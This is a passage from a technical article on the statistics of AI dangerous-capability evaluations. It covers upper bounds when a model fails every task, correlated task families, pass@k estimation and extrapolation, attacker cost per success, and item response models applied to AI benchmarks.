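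The Clopper-Pearson interval averaged 97.6% coverage, and its worst case was 95.0%. Guaranteeing that minimum requires a wider interval. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) explains that an exact interval has at least its stated coverage at every true rate, while a shorter approximate one may have it only on average.

### What happens near zero

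To claim that a model lacks a capability is to claim that its success rate is near zero, and neither study tested such low rates closely. When Bowyer and colleagues drew rates uniformly, only about five in every 100 were below 5%. In their extra runs for a model expected to do badly, the rates clustered around 17% and almost never fell below 5%. The most extreme fixed rate they tested was 95%, which is equivalent to 5% with successes and failures swapped.

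For a claim that a capability is absent, the dangerous error is an upper limit below the true rate. Two-sided coverage also counts intervals that lie entirely above the true rate, an error that only makes the model look more capable than it is. For example, if the true rate is 0.58% and there are 30 tasks, a single success gives a Wilson interval that starts at 0.59%, so coverage is only 84%. Brown and colleagues, who recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for up to 40 trials, describe such sharp drops in coverage at true rates very close to 0 and 100%. The lowest rate Arawjo tests, 2%, is above the rates where the deepest drops near 0 occur.

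For a one-sided Wilson limit, z becomes 1.645, and the limit after 30 failures is 2.71/(30 + 2.71), or 8.3%, compared with 9.5% for the exact bound. A model with a true rate just above 8.3% fails all 30 tasks 7.5% of the time, so the Wilson limit is wrong more often than the 5% it promises. The same calculation for the other methods gives:

| Method | One-sided 95% limit after 0 of 30 | Upper end of two-sided 95% interval | Chance that a model just above the one-sided limit fails all 30 |
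|---|---|---|---|
| Usual standard error or bootstrap | 0% | 0% | Nearly 100% |
| Jeffreys prior | 6.2% | 8.0% | 15% |
| Wilson | 8.3% | 11.4% | 7.5% |
| Uniform prior | 9.2% | 11.2% | 5.5% |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 9.5% | 11.6% | 5.0% |

Wilson is too low because it relies on a symmetric bell curve, but the number of successes has a lopsided distribution when the true rate is near zero. Brown and colleagues note that this lopsidedness is a secondary source of error in two-sided intervals but can be the larger one in one-sided intervals. Wilson's good two-sided results therefore do not carry over to a one-sided claim.

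The difference can change a decision. The one-sided Wilson limit drops below a 10% threshold after 25 straight failures, while the exact limit requires 29. A model whose true success rate is 10% fails 25 tasks in a row 7.2% of the time. An evaluator who prefers Wilson can avoid the problem by reporting the upper end of the two-sided interval, which is above the exact one-sided bound.

### Tasks that succeed or fail together

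All the methods so far assume independent tasks. Miller's remedy for questions that come in groups is the clustered standard error, a standard tool in the social sciences:

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different tasks in the same family, s̄ is the average score, and the sum counts every such pair in both orders. If scores within a family tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

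Suppose 30 tasks form five families of six, and a model solves all six tasks in one family and no others. Its score is 20%. The ordinary standard error is 7.3 percentage points, but the clustered standard error is 17.9 points, the same as for five independent tasks with one success. Miller found a similar effect in real data. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. On another reading test, RACE-H, the clustered one was only 10% larger.

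If the model fails every task, though, every score equals the average, so every product is zero and the clustered standard error is zero too. Resampling whole families, as METR does for its time horizons, also gives a standard error of zero for the success rate, because every family contains only failures.

Bowyer and colleagues tested clustered standard errors on simulated task families. They drew each family's success rate from a beta distribution around the model's overall rate, so the number of successes in a family follows a beta-binomial distribution. A second parameter, d, controls how much the families' rates differ. All families have nearly the same rate when d is large, but when d is small, a model tends to solve either most of a family's tasks or almost none of them.

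On small data sets, intervals from ordinary and clustered standard errors had too little coverage, as did the Wilson interval, which ignores families. Only a Bayesian interval based on the beta-binomial model had the right coverage at every size. To calculate it, the program draws 10,000 pairs of overall rate and d from their priors, weights each pair by how probable it makes the observed results, and takes the interval from the weighted rates.

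This is good evidence that evaluators should model families explicitly, but the test favored the Bayesian method because the simulated families followed the same beta-binomial model that the method assumed. Further runs changed the distribution of the overall rate, and the method still did well, but those runs kept the same family structure. Real task families may differ in other ways. For example, the AI model could fail nearly every task in most families and pass nearly every task in one.

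When a model has failed every task, the upper bound on its success rate can depend more on the assumed correlation within task families than on the choice of formula. With 30 tasks in five families of six, the exact bound is 9.5% if the tasks are independent. If the model always passes or fails all the tasks in a family together, there are only five independent results, and the bound is 45%. The beta-binomial model with d = 1, which corresponds to a correlation of one half between tasks in a family, gives about 23%.

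Thirty failures cannot show which of these figures is right, since they would look the same in all three cases. The evaluator can learn more by checking whether the successes of other models that solved some of the tasks clustered in the same families. This assumes that the new model's successes would cluster similarly. Without such data, counting families instead of tasks is the cautious choice.

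### Choosing a method

The exact one-sided bound is the best default for claiming that a model lacks a capability. Its guarantee holds at every true success rate if the tasks are independent draws. When a model fails all 30 tasks, the exact bound is only 1.2 percentage points above the Wilson limit. A Bayesian bound is reasonable if the evaluator states the prior and can defend it, but the Jeffreys prior is a poor choice for a test that should limit false reassurance to 5%.

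Wilson intervals suit other purposes, such as describing the score of an AI model that solves 9 of 30 independent tasks, where the evaluator cares about errors in both directions and benefits from a shorter interval. When tasks come in families and the AI model solves some of them, the beta-binomial model is the better-tested option for small sets. Bowyer and colleagues knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for such data, but a package on CRAN, the public software archive for the statistics language R, computes Wilson-type intervals for clustered results. Miller's clustered standard errors suit benchmarks with many independent families and plenty of both successes and failures, conditions that a dangerous capability evaluation with a few dozen very hard tasks seldom meets.

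## Many attempts at few tasks

Ten attempts at one task are like a family of ten identical tasks. If the model lacks a skill the task requires, all ten attempts fail for the same reason. Thirty tasks with ten attempts each therefore count as 300 trials for a claim about those tasks, but only 30 for a claim about the population of tasks. This is why the earlier bounds for the 300 failures were 1.0% for the tasks themselves and 9.5% for the population. The bound for any single task is 25.9%.

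### Three bounds from 300 failures

Suppose the claim covers only the 30 tasks in the test. The model has some success rate on each of them, p₁ to p₃₀, with an average of p̄. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all 300 fail is the product of the thirty terms (1 − pᵢ)^10. The evaluator doesn't know the individual rates, but the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means makes them unnecessary. It states that a product of positive numbers can only grow, or stay the same, if each number is replaced by their average:

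(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₃₀) ≤ (1 − p̄)^30

For a given average success rate p̄, the probability of failing every task is highest when all tasks have the same rate. With two tasks, for example, success rates of 0% and 20% give a probability of 1 × 0.8 = 0.80, while two rates of 10% give 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, the probability of 300 failures is therefore at most (1 − p̄)^300, which equals 5% when p̄ is 0.99%. If the average were any higher, 300 straight failures would have a probability below 5%, however unevenly the successes were spread. The sample size for estimating the average success rate on these 30 tasks is therefore 300, and that average is below 1.0% with 95% confidence.

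That average can hide a task that the model does fairly often. Each task had only ten attempts, and a model with a 25.9% success rate on a task would fail all ten 5% of the time, so the 95% upper bound for any one task is 25.9%. A model with that rate on one task and zero on the other 29 would average 0.86%, which the 300 failures do not exclude. The 25.9% bound holds for all 30 tasks at once, without a Bonferroni correction, because a model with a higher rate on even one task would succeed at least once in more than 95% of such tests.

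In a claim about the population of tasks, each task counts as one observation, however many times the model attempts it. A task is solved if at least one of the ten attempts succeeds, so the probability that the model solves a randomly drawn task is the population average of pass@10. The model solved none of the 30 tasks drawn, so this average is below 9.5%. The average success rate of a single attempt, pass@1, can't exceed pass@10, so it is below 9.5% too. The evaluator can't lower that figure without further assumptions, because the model might always solve 9.5% of tasks and never solve the rest, in which case nine of the ten attempts at each task add no information.

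The table compares three ways to spend 300 attempts, all of which fail. The figures are 95% upper bounds.

| Claim | 30 tasks, 10 attempts each | 300 tasks, 1 attempt each | 3 tasks, 100 attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate on the tested tasks | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Success rate on any single tested task | 25.9% | 95% | 3.0% |
| Average success rate in the population | 9.5% | 1.0% | 63% |
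| Average pass@10 in the population | 9.5% | 9.5% | 63% |

For claims about the population of tasks, 300 tasks with one attempt each are at least as good as 30 tasks with ten attempts each. Even the bound on pass@10 is no worse. Pass@10 is highest when every task has the same 1.0% success rate, and at that rate at least one of ten attempts succeeds 9.5% of the time. Evaluators repeat attempts mainly because tasks cost much more than attempts.

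Repeating tasks can't make up for tasks that are missing from the set. A random set of 30 tasks has a 21% chance of including none of the badly configured storage servers, whether each task is attempted ten times or ten thousand. Getting that chance below 5% takes 59 tasks.

### What extra attempts improve

The same distinction affects error bars when the model has some successes. Suppose an evaluator draws M tasks at random and the model attempts each one N times. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, split the variance of the average score, which is the square of its standard error, into two parts:

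Variance = τ²/M + E[p(1 − p)]/(M × N)

Here p is the model's success rate on a task, and τ² is the variance of p across tasks. E[p(1 − p)] is the variance of a single attempt within a task, averaged over tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the differences between tasks "data variance" and the randomness within them "prediction variance". Running more attempts per task reduces only the prediction variance, while adding more tasks reduces both.

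In the storage-server example, the success rate is 90% on one target in twenty and zero on the rest, so τ² is about 0.038 and the within-task variance is about 0.0045. With 30 randomly drawn tasks, the standard error is 3.8 percentage points for one attempt per task and 3.6 points for ten, so the 270 additional attempts reduce it by only about 0.2 points.

Extra attempts help more when success rates are less extreme. Miller worked through a case in which the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. In that case, making two attempts per task instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and making four cuts it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

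An evaluator who treats every attempt as a separate task will report error bars that are far too narrow. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with evenly spread success rates and 20 attempts at each, and the model scored 48%. Treating the 400 attempts as independent tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 points, while the formula above gave 7.3. When they added more attempts at the same 20 tasks, the incorrect standard error kept shrinking.

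If the model fails every attempt, both parts are estimated to be zero, and the standard error is useless for the reason given in the previous section. The evaluator can then use only the bounds in the table.

### From one attempt to several

The pass@k measure became popular through code generation, where a program can test many candidate solutions and keep one that works. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced OpenAI's Codex model and a set of 164 programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

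The obvious way to measure pass@100 is to make 100 attempts at each task and count the tasks with at least one success, but the result varies a lot from one test to the next. Chen and colleagues instead made 200 attempts per task and calculated what a random selection of them would have achieved. With n attempts at a task and c successes, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those selections that contain only failures. For example, if two out of ten attempts succeed, there are 252 ways to choose five attempts, and 56 of them include neither success. The estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The evaluator does this for each task and averages the results. The estimator is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true value.

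Estimating the success rate p as c/n and putting it into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a result that is too low on average. In the same example, it gives 67%. The curve flattens as p rises, so a c/n that is too low by chance reduces the result more than one that is too high by the same amount increases it.

A much larger error comes from averaging the success rates over all tasks before applying the formula. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times on each of 500 real software problems, for 60,000 runs in total. One agent, built on the model DeepSWE-preview, had an average success rate of 34.4% and a pass@5 of 52.9%. Its pass@5 would have been 88% if its success rate had been the same on every problem. It also succeeded in all five attempts on 15.5% of problems, compared with the 0.5% expected from a uniform rate. The agent almost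 always failed on many problems and almost always succeeded on many others, so retries helped less than the average rate would imply.

Evaluators who want to show that a capability is absent are more likely to make this error in reverse. If they find that pass@10 in the population is below 9.5%, they might use the formula to calculate a bound of 1.0% on the single-attempt rate. That bound is correct only if every task is equally hard for the model. Without that assumption, the bound is still 9.5%, as the table shows.

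Results also depend on temperature, which controls how much randomness the model uses in choosing its words. For one of the smaller Codex models, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts, because varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. An evaluator who chooses the best temperature for pass@1 may therefore underestimate what the model can do in 100 attempts. Attempts can differ even at a temperature of zero. Bjarnason and colleagues still found standard deviations above 1.5 points between some agents' repeated runs, and the runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text.

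### How unevenly models succeed

In METR's time-horizon tests, a model normally gets six runs at each task. OpenAI's GPT-5, a model from 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its success rate had been 50% on every task, it would have succeeded in all six runs on only about 2% of them and failed all six on another 2%. Most of the uncertainty about whether GPT-5 could do a two-hour task therefore came from which task it was given.

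Some tasks in the bottom third, which the model "always failed", may still have been within its reach, because six failures exclude only success rates above 39%. The thirds are also rough, because METR had few tasks of this length.

Studies with many more attempts have found success rates that are very low but not zero. In the Codex paper, the success rate on one of the three example problems was 0.5%. Ten attempts at that problem would all fail 95% of the time, and 100 attempts would all fail 61% of the time. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) raised the share of problems that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved on a software benchmark from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt score by any system at the time was 43%.

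In such experiments, the share of solved tasks often rises smoothly as the number of attempts, k, increases over a very wide range. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues explain why in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). On a single task, the chance of failing every attempt shrinks exponentially with k. A 50% success rate leaves a 0.1% chance of ten straight failures. But the average over tasks shrinks much more slowly if there are enough tasks with success rates near zero. If the rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the average chance of failing all k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is still 9% after ten attempts and 1% after 100. The easy tasks are soon solved, and further gains come from harder ones. When the researchers tested how often prompts got past models' safeguards, Llama 3 8B had no such concentration of very low success rates, and its average chance of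 failure did not follow the slow curve.

Other tasks have stayed unsolved through every attempt so far. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues released results for 10,000 attempts at each problem in several sets. Llama 3 70B never solved 87 of the 140 programming contest problems. For each of those 87, 10,000 failures put the upper bound on the model's success rate at 0.03%, which is close to what most people mean when they say a model can't do something. The result applies only to this 2024 model with that set-up.

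The spread also affects what a low score implies about later training. Milletarì and Kundu compared an open model, Qwen 3.8 27B, before and after reinforcement learning on business tasks. In simulated banking support, its average success rate rose from 48% to 62%. But across all five types of business in the test, the difference between the two versions had almost disappeared by pass@20. Training had mostly made the model more reliable at tasks it could already do occasionally. So if a model succeeds at a dangerous task 2% of the time, someone might be able to train it to succeed most of the time. Milletarì and Kundu point out that training can also make new tasks solvable, so pass@k is not an upper limit on what a model could do after training.

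Agents are similarly inconsistent outside programming. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) tested agents on web browser tasks and found that the share solved at least once in three attempts was often more than 20 percentage points higher than the share solved all three times.

### Predicting more attempts than the evaluator made

An attacker may make more attempts at a task than the evaluator did. The Codex paper's estimator of pass@k doesn't cover this case because it requires n, the evaluator's number of attempts per task, to be at least k. A different estimator would not solve the problem in general. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that results from n attempts per task do not in general determine pass@k for any k above n, even with an unlimited number of tasks.

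The first section described two models that both average 30%. One always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the rest, while the other has a 30% chance on each task. Their pass@10 is 30% and 97% respectively, but one attempt per task can't distinguish them, no matter how many tasks there are. Two attempts per task would distinguish these two models, but for any given number of attempts per task, there are other pairs that can't be distinguished.

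The evaluator can still calculate a worst case. Singh and Singh show that the average chance of failing all k attempts is at least the average chance of failing all n attempts, raised to the power k/n. In the running example, the average chance of failing all ten attempts is at least 90.5%. For 100 attempts the power is 10, and 0.905^10 is 37%, so pass@100 in the population may be as high as 63%. The worst case is a model that succeeds about 1% of the time on every task. It has a 5% chance of failing all 300 attempts in the test, but it would solve nearly two thirds of the tasks in the population given 100 attempts at each.

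For an evaluator worried about retries, the worst case is a model with low success rates on many tasks, whereas the worst case for pass@1, which measures single attempts, is a model that always solves a few tasks and never solves the rest.

Singh and Singh also used the 10,000-attempt data to see how wide the range is in practice, assuming so many problems that ordinary sampling error disappears. For Llama 3 8B on a set of mathematics problems, an evaluator who made 16 attempts per problem could conclude only that the share still unsolved after 1,000 attempts was between 0.1% and 17%. The true figure was 6.7%. With 64 attempts per problem, the range narrowed to between 6.6% and 6.8%. The extra attempts were well worth making there, though real evaluations with a few dozen tasks would also have sampling error.

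To get a single forecast instead of a range, the evaluator has to assume something about how success rates are distributed across problems. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) assume that the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They fit the curve to the counts of successes and failures, then use it to predict pass@k. They also give each new attempt to the least-attempted of the problems that look hardest, rather than dividing attempts equally. Easy problems add little information about pass@k at large k, since a model with a success rate of either 25% or 75% will almost certainly succeed within 100 attempts. In their comparisons with the 10,000-attempt data, this method predicted the true curve far better than extending a straight line on a logarithmic plot.

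The forecasts still depend on the beta distribution being roughly right. When Singh and Singh fitted the same kind of model, it predicted that Llama 3 70B would leave 4.3% of mathematics problems unsolved after 1,000 attempts, compared with about 3.0% in the data. On a set of easier problems it predicted 0.001%, while the data implied about 0.2%. Almost all of the remaining failures there came from one problem. The language model had solved it 13 times in 10,000 but had a success rate above 20% on every other problem, and no smooth curve fits that pattern. For dangerous capabilities, the error on the mathematics problems is more worrying, though proportionally smaller, because it makes the language model look less capable than it is.

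### Hierarchical models

The bound on the average success rate in the population is 1.0% if all tasks have the same rate and 9.5% if the model always or never solves each task. Real task sets fall between these two extremes. A hierarchical model can use information about where a task set falls, because it describes both the attempts within each task and the variation between tasks.

The simplest example is the beta-binomial model from the previous section, applied to tasks instead of task families. The more success rates differ between tasks, the smaller its parameter d is. For the 300 failures, the bound on the population average is 1.4% with d = 10, 3.4% with d = 1 and 7.6% with d = 0.1. As with task families, the evaluator has to take d from other models' results. The DeepSWE-preview agent's average of 34.4% and pass@5 of 52.9% correspond to a d of about 0.6, which gives a bound of 4.3%.

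This estimate is better than either extreme, but it assumes that success rates vary across 30 hard hacking tasks in the same way as they do across ordinary software problems for a different model with a much higher average success rate. Even for the agent used on the software problems, the fit is only approximate, since it predicts that all five attempts succeed on 18% of problems and the observed figure is 15.5%. An evaluator who can't defend a value of d should report 9.5%.

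Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute built a more general tool, *HiBayES*, for evaluations with several levels, in which attempts belong to tasks, tasks to subdomains and subdomains to domains. They designed it partly for agent tests, where the cost of each run may limit the evaluator to fewer than 20 data points. The software estimates a success rate for each group, in log-odds, and treats these rates as draws from a shared bell curve, whose center and width it estimates at the same time. This method, called partial pooling, moves the estimate for a group with little data toward the shared center and leaves the estimate for a group with plenty of data close to that group's own average.

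One example in HiBayES combines 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 47% of the coding questions and 84% of the reasoning questions correctly. A simple average over all the answers is about 78%, because most of the questions test reasoning. HiBayES estimates the overall rate at roughly 65%, halfway between the two domains, with a wide interval that reflects how much the two domains' scores differ.

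*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared this approach with three kinds of confidence interval. On an agent benchmark, the approach's estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. This stability is useful when data are scarce, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because estimates that depend partly on a prior will change less as data come in, even if the prior is wrong.

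The prior matters most when there are no successes. A program that only finds the best-fitting beta distribution, as Kazdan and colleagues' does, will estimate an average success rate of zero. A Bayesian program like HiBayES will give a positive upper limit that depends on the prior. In the example with coding and reasoning questions, Luettgau and colleagues used a prior that puts most of its probability on overall success rates between 10% and 90%. This is sensible for ordinary benchmarks, but an evaluator with 30 very hard tasks would need a different prior, and would have to justify both its center and how much it allows success rates to vary between tasks. Hierarchical models are more useful for supporting claims that a capability is absent once the AI model has solved a few tasks, or when the evaluator analyses it together with other AI models that have.

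### What a rare success costs an attacker

The right k for an evaluation depends on how many attempts an attacker could make. Suppose a developer wants to rule out a 10% chance that a model succeeds at a particular task within 100 attempts. A success rate of 0.105% per attempt gives that chance, so ruling it out takes 2,844 failures in a row. This is about 100 times the 29 straight failures needed to rule out a 10% success rate in a single attempt, because each trial is now a block of 100 attempts. The ten failed attempts in the running example are far too few, since a model with a 25% success rate could have produced them and would be practically certain to succeed within 100.

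If the claim is instead about the population of tasks, the developer needs 100 attempts at each of 29 randomly drawn tasks, with no successes. This takes about the same number of attempts. It rules out an average pass@100 of 10% across the population, but any one of the tasks could still have a higher rate.

Evaluations of large cyberattacks usually have far fewer attempts. In one UK AI Security Institute test, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step intrusion described earlier, in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. If its true success rate is 20%, an evaluator who ran only three attempts would see no successes about half the time.

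Attackers care about money as well as the number of attempts. The security company Irregular therefore recommends reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeeded. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* gives two examples from its own tests of a leading model:

| Challenge | Success rate | Cost per run | Expected cost per success |
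|---|---|---|---|
| Misused cryptographic scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 |

Many criminals could afford the $224 that a success costs on the first challenge, even though a 1.7% success rate sounds like near-inability. The second challenge has a higher success rate but costs four times as much per success, so ranking the two by success rate alone would put them in the wrong order for an attacker on a budget.

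These cost estimates are uncertain because the success rates are uncertain. One success in 24 runs would give a rate of 4.16%, and with so few runs the exact 95% interval would extend from 0.1% to 21%. The expected cost could then range from about $190 to $38,000. Prices also change, and a real attacker may have better or worse tools than the evaluator.

Irregular has continued to use the measure for newer models. *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 solved more challenges than GPT-5.4 on one of Irregular's sets, at a lower cost per success. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's cost per success was similar to GPT-5.5's or slightly higher. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rates on the hardest set were low, but each challenge it solved there required breaking into a current, widely used system under test conditions.

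Low success rates matter most when attackers have many targets, can retry easily and lose little when they fail. They matter less for a government that wants to enter one well-defended system unnoticed. A failed attempt may alert the defenders or close the route for good, so the government needs a high chance of success in the first few attempts. Failed attempts can also change the odds of later ones, which pass@k calculations don't account for. Defenders may fix the weakness, or the attacker may learn from the failure.

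The attacker must also be able to recognize a success. Using pass@k assumes that something can pick out a successful attempt, as the tests did for Codex. A fine-tuned version of Codex produced at least one correct program in 100 samples for 77.5% of problems. When Chen and colleagues had to choose one sample without running the tests, the best method they tried chose a correct program for only 44.5% of problems. A hacker usually knows at once whether an attack has worked, but someone with 100 protocols for growing a virus would have to try them in a laboratory, so a 1% success rate is much less useful to that person.

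When a model never solves a task, Irregular recommends reporting how much the evaluator spent before giving up, since failure after $10,000 is very different from failure after $2. By the rule of three, the expected cost per success is at least about a third of the total spent on the task, so an evaluator who has spent $10,000 can exclude an expected cost below about $3,300. With ten attempts at $3.81 each, the exact calculation excludes only expected costs below $15.

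## Models that separate ability from task difficulty

A bound on the success rate does not depend on how hard the tasks were. Zero successes in 30 tasks rule out rates above 9.5% whether the tasks are classroom exercises or the hardest puzzles from a professional hacking contest, even though failing the exercises would suggest a much weaker AI. Item response models, which psychologists developed for exams and aptitude tests, account for difficulty. They place every test-taker and every question on one scale, so that results on some questions predict results on others.

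### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability of success depends only on the gap between the AI's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, b:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

An AI whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. It succeeds 73% of the time if its ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% if two units above, and 98% if four units above. When the difficulty exceeds the ability by the same amounts, the success and failure rates swap, so the AI succeeds on only 2% of tasks that are four units too hard.

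The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, a, for each task:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A task's discrimination, a, is how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. The Rasch model sets a to 1 for every task, so an AI whose ability is one unit above a task's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time. If a is 2, the AI succeeds 88% of the time. A task with low discrimination separates strong AIs from weak ones poorly, perhaps because success on it is mostly luck.

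An evaluator can't observe ability or difficulty directly, so both have to be estimated from a table of results for many AIs on many tasks. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that make those results most probable. Tasks that only the strongest AIs solve are estimated to be hard. The model's predictions depend only on the gaps between ability and difficulty, so adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would change no prediction. The evaluator therefore has to choose a zero point, often the average AI. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) notes that the scale for a hidden quantity of this kind is arbitrary. A reader can't interpret an ability of 1.5 without knowing which tasks and AIs were used to fit the model.

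Once evaluators have estimated the tasks' difficulties from other AIs' results, they can give a new AI only some of the tasks and still compare it with AIs that attempted different ones. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) recommends using a Wright map, which plots test-takers and tasks along a single line. The map makes it easy to see when the tasks cluster in one part of the scale and leave the rest empty.

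### How much a task can reveal

An AI almost certainly fails a task that is four units too hard, and so does an AI that is slightly stronger, so the failure hardly distinguishes them. Fisher information measures how much an attempt narrows the estimate of ability. For one attempt at one task it is

I = a²P(1 − P)

With a discrimination of 1, a task provides the most information, 0.25, when the AI has an even chance of solving it. If the task's difficulty is four units above the AI's ability, the chance of success is 1.8% and the information is 0.018. Thirty such tasks provide 0.53 in total, about the same as two well-matched tasks. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information, so it is 1.4 units for the 30 hard tasks and 0.37 for 30 well-matched ones.

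Higher discrimination helps only when a task's difficulty is close to the model's ability. At a matching difficulty, a task with a discrimination of 2 gives as much information as four ordinary tasks. But its curve flattens out sooner, and when it is four units too hard, it gives less than a tenth as much information as an equally hard ordinary task.

Ordinary benchmarks differ in the same way. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the questions in BoolQ and HellaSwag, two language benchmarks, were nearly equal in difficulty and each provided little information. The science questions in ARC Challenge varied more in difficulty and separated AIs much better.

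### What failures alone can establish

If an AI fails all 30 tasks, the probability of that result is the product of the 30 failure probabilities, 1 − P. This product keeps rising toward 100% as the assumed ability falls, so the best-fitting ability is minus infinity. If a program reports a finite ability for such an AI, the number comes from a prior or a software setting.

An upper bound still exists. Suppose that the 30 tasks are equally hard, with a known difficulty and a discrimination of 1. Putting the 9.5% bound into the Rasch formula gives

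θ − b = ln(0.095/0.905) = −2.25

The AI's ability is therefore at least 2.25 units below the difficulty of the tasks, with 95% confidence. If the tasks were four units easier, an AI exactly at this bound would be 1.75 units above their difficulty and would succeed 85% of the time. The failures are therefore consistent with any success rate from zero to 85% on those easier tasks. If the easier tasks are enough to cause serious harm, the test has established almost nothing about the danger.

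Adding a prior produces a single estimate of ability, but that estimate depends mostly on the prior. For example, an AI might fail all 30 tasks, each with a difficulty of 4, when the prior is a bell curve centered on zero to match earlier AIs. The AI's most probable ability is then −0.4 if the prior has a standard deviation of 1, and −1.3 if it has a standard deviation of 3. An AI with an ability of exactly zero would fail all 30 tasks 58% of the time, so the failures give the evaluator little reason to move away from the center of the prior.

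When tasks vary in difficulty, failures on the easier ones lower the upper bound on an AI's ability the most. Suppose an evaluation has ten tasks at difficulty 0, ten at 2 and ten at 4. If the AI fails all 30, the upper bound on its ability is −1.23. The ten easiest tasks alone would have given a bound of −1.05, so the other twenty lower it by less than 0.2 units. An evaluator who wants to strengthen a claim that an AI lacks a capability should usually add easier tasks rather than harder ones.

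The AI may solve some of the easier tasks, which also helps. Suppose it solves eight of the ten easiest tasks, three of the middle ten and none of the ten hardest. Its estimated ability is 1.1, with a 90% interval from about 0.3 to 1.9. Its success rate is then below about 11% on the hardest tasks, nearly as tight a bound as failing 30 hard tasks would have given, and between 58% and 87% on the easiest. The evaluator can now report the difficulty at which the AI starts to fail most tasks. But the 11% bound depends on the assumed shape of the curve, because ten failures alone exclude only rates above 26%.

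A set in which every task is trivial has the opposite defect. If an AI solves all 30, its ability has no finite best estimate, only a lower bound 2.25 units above the tasks' difficulty. That result cannot support a claim that the AI lacks a dangerous capability, because it puts no upper limit on what the AI can do. If the AI fails the trivial tasks, the evaluator should first suspect a broken tool or a refusal, even though the failures would seem to be strong evidence that the capability is absent.

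### Fits to real results

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, November 2026) reports a Rasch analysis of defensive hacking. In each of its 250 tasks, an AI agent gets a real software repository in which the researchers planted security flaws. The agent must find and repair the flaws without knowing what or where they are, and a program then checks that the attacks fail and the software still works. Eleven agents made four attempts at each task, 11,000 in all.

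The strongest agent, built on Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 67% of attempts. Every agent attempted every task equally often, so the fitted abilities follow the success rates. The analysis adds the positions of the tasks on the same scale. On the task of median difficulty, it gives the top group of agents a 77% chance of success, the middle group 61% and the lowest group 42%. The top and bottom groups are only about 1.5 units apart, so a four-unit gap is large by comparison.

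The fit puts 66 tasks above the strongest agent's ability, so the agent should solve each of them less than half the time. Refitting the model to 300 resampled versions of the data gave a 95% interval of 48 to 78 tasks, so this number is quite uncertain even with 250 tasks in total. An agent can still solve some tasks above its ability. The Opus agent failed all four attempts at only 52 tasks, so it must have solved at least 14 of the 66 at least once.

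Twenty of the tasks were not solved by any agent. Their difficulty has no finite best estimate, for the same reason that there is no finite best estimate of ability for an AI that fails every task. This is a problem for dangerous capability evaluations, whose designers often want tasks that no current AI can do. If every AI fails all 30 tasks, the evaluator can conclude that the new AI's ability is at least 2.25 units below their difficulty, but cannot tell where on the scale that difficulty lies. Ordinary task sets can also contain tasks that no AI solves. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) fitted a model to results from 32 AIs and found 43 of 500 programming problems and 30 of 500 mathematics problems that all of them failed.

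The Gonzalez-Pumariega fit also treats an agent's four attempts at a task as independent once ability and difficulty are known, although repeated attempts tend to succeed or fail together. It counts attempts blocked by the AI provider's safety filter as failures, so its ability estimates reflect the filter's blocking as well as the agent's skill.

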